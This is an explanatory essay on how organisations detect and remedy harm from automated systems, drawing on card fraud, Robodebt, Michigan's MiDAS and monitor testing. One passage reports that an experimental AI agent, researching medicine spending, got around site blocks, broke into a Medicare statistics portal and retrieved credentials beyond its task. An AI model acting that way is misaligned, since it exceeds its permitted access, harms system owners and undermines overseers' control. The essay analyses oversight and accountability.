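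A monitor that raises no alerts may be broken, or it may have found nothing wrong. The bank can find out which by sending a harmless test case through the monitor every hour and notifying staff if no alert follows within 15 minutes. It would then discover a complete failure within about an hour and a quarter. It should also compare the number of actions its agents took with the number the monitor reviewed. If the agents took a million actions and the monitor reviewed 900,000, a tenth went unchecked.

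Neither test shows whether the monitor's judgments are good. To find out, people have to plant realistic faults and review a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed. Companies can't yet leave this to outside suppliers with much confidence, since participants in NIST's workshops didn't know whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on the market. The work doesn't have to grow with the number of agents. If a monitor misses 30 of 300 planted faults, its miss rate for faults of that kind is probably between 7% and 14%, whether the agents take ten thousand actions a day or ten million.

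## Harm that supervisors find only afterwards

A bank can estimate how much harm its monitoring misses by planting faults and sampling its records, but it can't prevent the harm it has already missed. An auditor, a customer or a court may find that harm later. How much the delay matters depends mainly on whether anyone can still undo the damage.

Harm is reversible if someone can put things back as they were, as when a bank refunds a duplicate fee. It is compensable if nobody can do that but money can leave the person about as well off as before. Some harm is neither, such as a death, a year spent in prison or the publication of someone's medical records. The table shows the same detection delay for all three kinds of harm.

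| Fault found after 30 days | What anyone can still do |
|---|---|
| A bank charges a customer a $40 fee twice | Return the $40 |
| A bank wrongly blocks a deposit, and a family loses the house it was buying | Pay the extra cost of a similar house |
| Hospital software drops an allergy warning, and a patient dies on the third day | Nothing for the patient |

Undetected harm can also move from one category to the next. Suppose an agency wrongly demands $4,000 from someone. In the first week, it can undo most of the harm by withdrawing the demand. After two months, the person may have sold their car to pay, so the agency owes them the $4,000 and the cost of replacing the car. After a year, they may have lost their home or their health.

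### Card fraud and instant payments

Payment card fraud is close to the best case for harm discovered late. The card has a limit, the customer is likely to recognise a payment they didn't make, and the bank has a record of it. The customer's bank can often recover the money from the shop's bank through a card network procedure called a chargeback. If a thief charges $40 a month and the customer notices after two months, the bank refunds all $80, though the bank or the shop usually bears the loss.

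Under US law, a customer's protection depends partly on how quickly they act. Under Regulation E, someone who reports a lost or stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500. A customer who doesn't report unauthorised payments within 60 days of the bank sending the statement can be liable for everything stolen after those 60 days. The rule allows weeks for reporting because ordinary customers read their statements about once a month.

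Instant bank transfers leave much less time to reverse a fraud than card payments do. The money arrives within seconds, and a fraudster can move it through several accounts in the next few minutes. In many of these frauds, the fraudster tricks the customer into making the transfer, so the record shows a valid payment. A customer who realises after 20 minutes may already be too late, but could notice a fraudulent card payment after two months and still be in time.

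Early reports can still help with slower transfers. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center reported that in 2024 it tried to freeze the money in about 3,000 frauds, and that banks froze $562 million of the $848 million at stake, or 66%. But the public reported $16.6 billion in losses to the centre that year, so the frozen money was only about 3% of the total. The centre attempts a freeze only where it has a reasonable chance of success, so 66% is a poor guide to an average victim's chances.

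Since October 2024, Britain has instead required banks to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a domestic transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that victims got back £112 million in the rule's first nine months, or 88% of the money lost in the cases it covered. That figure measures reimbursement by the banks, and the fraudsters may have kept nearly all the money. Victims elsewhere recover less; the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024.

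A bank can also give itself more time to investigate a suspicious transfer by holding it before it goes out. UK law now allows banks up to 72 more hours to do this. The delay removes the main benefit of an instant payment, but only for payments the bank suspects.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Card fraud usually comes to light because a customer complains. The best-known account of supervision by complaint is *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz. It compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of what agencies do for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups detect violations and seek a remedy from agencies, courts or Congress.

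McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress, which critics had accused of neglecting oversight, sensibly preferred fire alarms (responding to complaints) to patrols (inspecting agencies itself). Patrols waste time on agencies that are behaving well, and because they examine only a sample, they miss many violations that hurt someone. Complaints direct attention to the violations people object to, and citizens do much of the work of finding them.

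The same reasoning applies to automated systems, and it is strong when victims can raise the alarm. For that to work, they must know they were harmed and be able to complain, someone must believe them, and the complaint must reach a person who can change the system. A refused borrower often doesn't know they were harmed, because nobody records how the lender would have treated someone else.

Supervisors can learn of a fault even if few of its victims complain. If a fault harms 400 people and each has an independent 1% chance of complaining, there is a 98% chance of at least one complaint. But one complaint among thousands looks like an isolated mistake. The organisation can correct that person's case, record the complaint as resolved and leave the fault in place for the other 399. Supervision that relies on complaints therefore still needs someone to actively look for patterns across them.

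### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to demand repayment from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business. In 2023, the official inquiry, a Royal Commission, called the scheme "a costly failure of public administration", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

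Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but according to Information Age, the scheme took their income from tax records and averaged it over the year. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims the full benefit for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if they earned A$500 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights without work, and the student receives a demand for A$2,600 they don't owe.

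Averaging is accurate for someone with a steady income, but many people on benefits don't have one. The government acknowledged in early 2017 that about one in five people who received a first letter turned out to owe nothing once they had explained their income. That figure leaves out people who owed nothing but paid or never replied. The true error rate may never be known, because in 2020 the government reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero instead of recalculating it. According to APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator, the official inquiry found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

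Government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports the inquiry's conclusion that the scheme was known to be inconsistent with the law from its inception. The department went from reviewing about 20,000 cases a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week by late 2016. Thousands of people complained publicly within months.

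These victims knew the government was demanding money, but many didn't know how it had calculated the sum. They could complain, but the department expected them to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Those who appealed could win, and from March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings in those individual cases and did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other victims and their lawyers couldn't use them.

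The complaints therefore failed mainly at the last step. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) makes 57 recommendations, many of which address that step. It recommends a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials, publication of important first-level decisions, and better ways for frontline staff to report problems. It also recommends that the agency stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, which would keep the harm reversible for longer. Finally, it recommends giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions, so that finding errors would not depend only on complaints.

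An ombudsman had investigated the scheme in 2017, but the Royal Commission found that officials had misled the ombudsman's office about their legal advice. The Commission describes the ombudsman, the lawyers, the tribunal and the information commissioner as checks that might have stopped the scheme "but did not or could not". A Federal Court test case ended the use of averaging in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began and five years after the first legal advice.

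The government repaid about A$750 million and settled a class action in 2020, with A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the inquiry had produced new evidence, it agreed to pay another A$475 million. These payments could not undo all the harm. SBS's *Criminal charges, 'cruel' treatment* reports that the inquiry concluded despair over the scheme had caused suicides.

### Michigan's unemployment system

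In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud in benefit claims. Court records in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit by people MiDAS had accused, describe a method much like Robodebt's. MiDAS could spread a person's earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, so someone who worked for the first month and claimed benefits for the next two appeared to have hidden their wages.

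When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent a multiple-choice questionnaire and recorded a finding of fraud if the person did not reply within ten days. The agency sent many questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, and some concerned claims from years earlier. The penalty was usually four times the disputed amount, on top of repayment, so someone accused of taking $3,000 owed $15,000 plus interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

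The agency later reviewed its own findings, with these results:

| Fraud findings, October 2013 to August 2015 | Number | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Made by software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Made with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

An earlier review of 22,427 automatic fraud findings had put the error rate at 93%. The rate was 44% for cases that involved a person, which is still far too high for accusations of fraud. Those cases may have been different to begin with, so human involvement may not explain the lower rate.

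Many Michigan victims couldn't complain in time because they didn't know about the finding against them until the state took their money, often after the 30-day appeal period had passed. Others tried to call, but the state's auditor general reported in 2016 that the agency had left most calls to its staff unanswered. This failure is especially damaging when oversight relies on complaints, because the agency could mistake unanswered calls for a lack of complaints.

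Lawyers for claimants did see a pattern, and a union and several claimants sued in April 2015. Later that year, nearly two years after the system launched, the agency stopped making findings by software alone. It finished its review in 2017 and refunded about $21 million. The refunds didn't repair ruined credit, and some people had already declared bankruptcy. In 2022 the state agreed to pay a further $20 million, after its highest court ruled that victims could seek damages for a violation of the state constitution.

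MiDAS made false accusations so often that a small inspection could have found the fault almost at once. If 85% of findings are wrong, a supervisor who checks ten at random has less than one chance in 100 million of finding no error. Checking those ten cases properly might have taken a day or two. Complaints work best alongside some inspection, which can take little effort when the fault is common.

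### The Medicare portal

In the two benefit schemes, victims knew about the harm long before anyone fixed the system. Services Australia, which also ran Robodebt, didn't notice when an AI agent broke into one of its websites in June 2026. OpenAI was testing the agent, an experimental model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the agent's task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions.

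The site provides statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent first used the site for routine access to data, then found a way around its blocks. Much of the following timeline comes from almost 100 pages of official emails and messages reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

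| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in some accounts) | The agent fails to get non-public data from a health institute, then breaks into the Medicare statistics site |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident during a review of past tests |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
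| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the site offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
| 24 September | The prime minister announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing |
| 10 November | The government accepts all 18 recommendations of a rapid review |

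The site stayed open for 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to record what its agent had done and at least 29 more to tell the agency, which closed the site five days later. The delay in telling the agency was the easiest to avoid. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

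The first notice was wrong or incomplete even after that wait. OpenAI's email of 10 September said its review had found no evidence that credentials, such as passwords or keys, had been accessed, and a briefing for the minister eight days later repeated this. By the end of the month, OpenAI was reporting that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. An early notice therefore needs later corrections, and the recipient should check the claims itself where it can.

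Kwon also agreed that the break-in might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. Complaint-based oversight usually relies on the victim to report the harm, but here only the company responsible could do so. The email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and nine days passed before it reached the people in charge of national policy.

The known damage was small. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records, and the government called the impact relatively minor. Staff could still reverse most of the harm after 88 days by closing the site, fixing the code and replacing any stolen credentials. If the agent had copied patients' diagnoses and posted them online, even an alert on the second day might have been too late, because nobody can make a published diagnosis secret again.

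### What late discovery can still achieve

The most obvious benefit of discovering harm afterwards is the chance to repair it, and card refunds show how well repair can work. Repair requires a record of who lost what, and it gets harder as time passes. Michigan could return the money it had seized far more easily than it could restore someone's credit rating.

Finding one fault can also lead people to look for others. OpenAI found the Australian incidents because the attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to review earlier tests. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review to have AI models examine about 50 petabytes of data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review went back to November 2025.

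Discovering harm may also prevent a repeat, or at least shorten the next delay. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's evidence that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that it told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. That is much faster than the 83 days between the Medicare break-in and the email, but the notice still came after a hack.

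Organisations don't always act on what they learn. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* describes a national audit, published more than two years after the Robodebt report, which found that Services Australia had not fully implemented the recommendations on data matching. It had published only 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols. Anyone who relies on finding harm afterwards to prevent it from recurring should check that the fixes have been made.

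### Whether the threat of liability deters

Manheim and Homewood class liability as a remedy, along with appeals and the correction of wrong decisions, but it can also prevent harm if a company takes more care beforehand because it expects to pay afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed when this works. Liability gives injurers too little incentive to take care if they can't pay for all the harm they cause or can escape a lawsuit, for example because nobody can trace the harm to them or the victims don't bring a claim.

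Suppose a safeguard costs a company $300,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a $10 million harm from 10% to 5%. The safeguard prevents $500,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth having. A company that always paid for the harm would buy it. But suppose victims trace the harm in half of cases and bring a claim in 60% of those. The company then pays only 30% of the time, and the safeguard saves it just $150,000:

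saving to the company = 5% × 0.5 × 0.6 × $10 million = $150,000

The company is better off without the safeguard. A court could in principle restore the incentive by raising damages to $33 million, which is $10 million divided by 0.3. But if the company has only $15 million, it can't lose more than that, and the safeguard still saves it only $225,000.

Card fraud meets Shavell's conditions fairly well. Payments can be traced through records, banks can cover the losses, and customers can make a claim with one phone call. Britain's rule on instant payments gives the same incentive to prevent fraud to the bank that receives the stolen money, which previously had less reason to look for accounts that fraudsters were using.

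Robodebt also met Shavell's conditions in the end. Lawyers traced the harm to the scheme, the government could pay, and victims brought a class action. But taxpayers paid the settlement, not the officials who ignored the warnings. The scheme promised immediate budget savings, and the bill came years later. Shavell's conditions assume that whoever decides about safety also bears the loss, which is often untrue of a government department and sometimes of a large company. In Michigan, victims first had to spend about seven years establishing that they could claim damages from the state at all.

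In the Medicare case, investigators could trace the harm because OpenAI reported it, and OpenAI could have paid for the damage many times over. But nobody had brought a criminal case by November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

Heavier penalties could make companies less willing to report incidents. Suppose the penalty is $10 million and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering an unreported incident. A company that reports pays $10 million, while one that stays silent pays $1 million on average. A regulator could make reporting cheaper than silence by adding a penalty of more than $90 million for concealment, or by cutting the penalty for reported incidents below $1 million. Cutting the penalty would also weaken the incentive to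 prevent incidents.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), Australia's rapid review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting within a time limit and explore legal protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. It also calls for options for a new offence, under which a company could be guilty if its AI model caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. The government has accepted the recommendations but has not published the review. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027, which will include a regulator with power to impose significant penalties.

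Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". On Shavell's account, wealth alone doesn't make fines ineffective, because a rich company can pay for more of the harm it causes, and the fine only has to exceed what the company saves by being careless. Walsh's proposal makes more sense as an answer to the problem in Robodebt, because the people who decide about safety would face some of the consequences. It may also be needed for harms too large for even the richest company to pay for.
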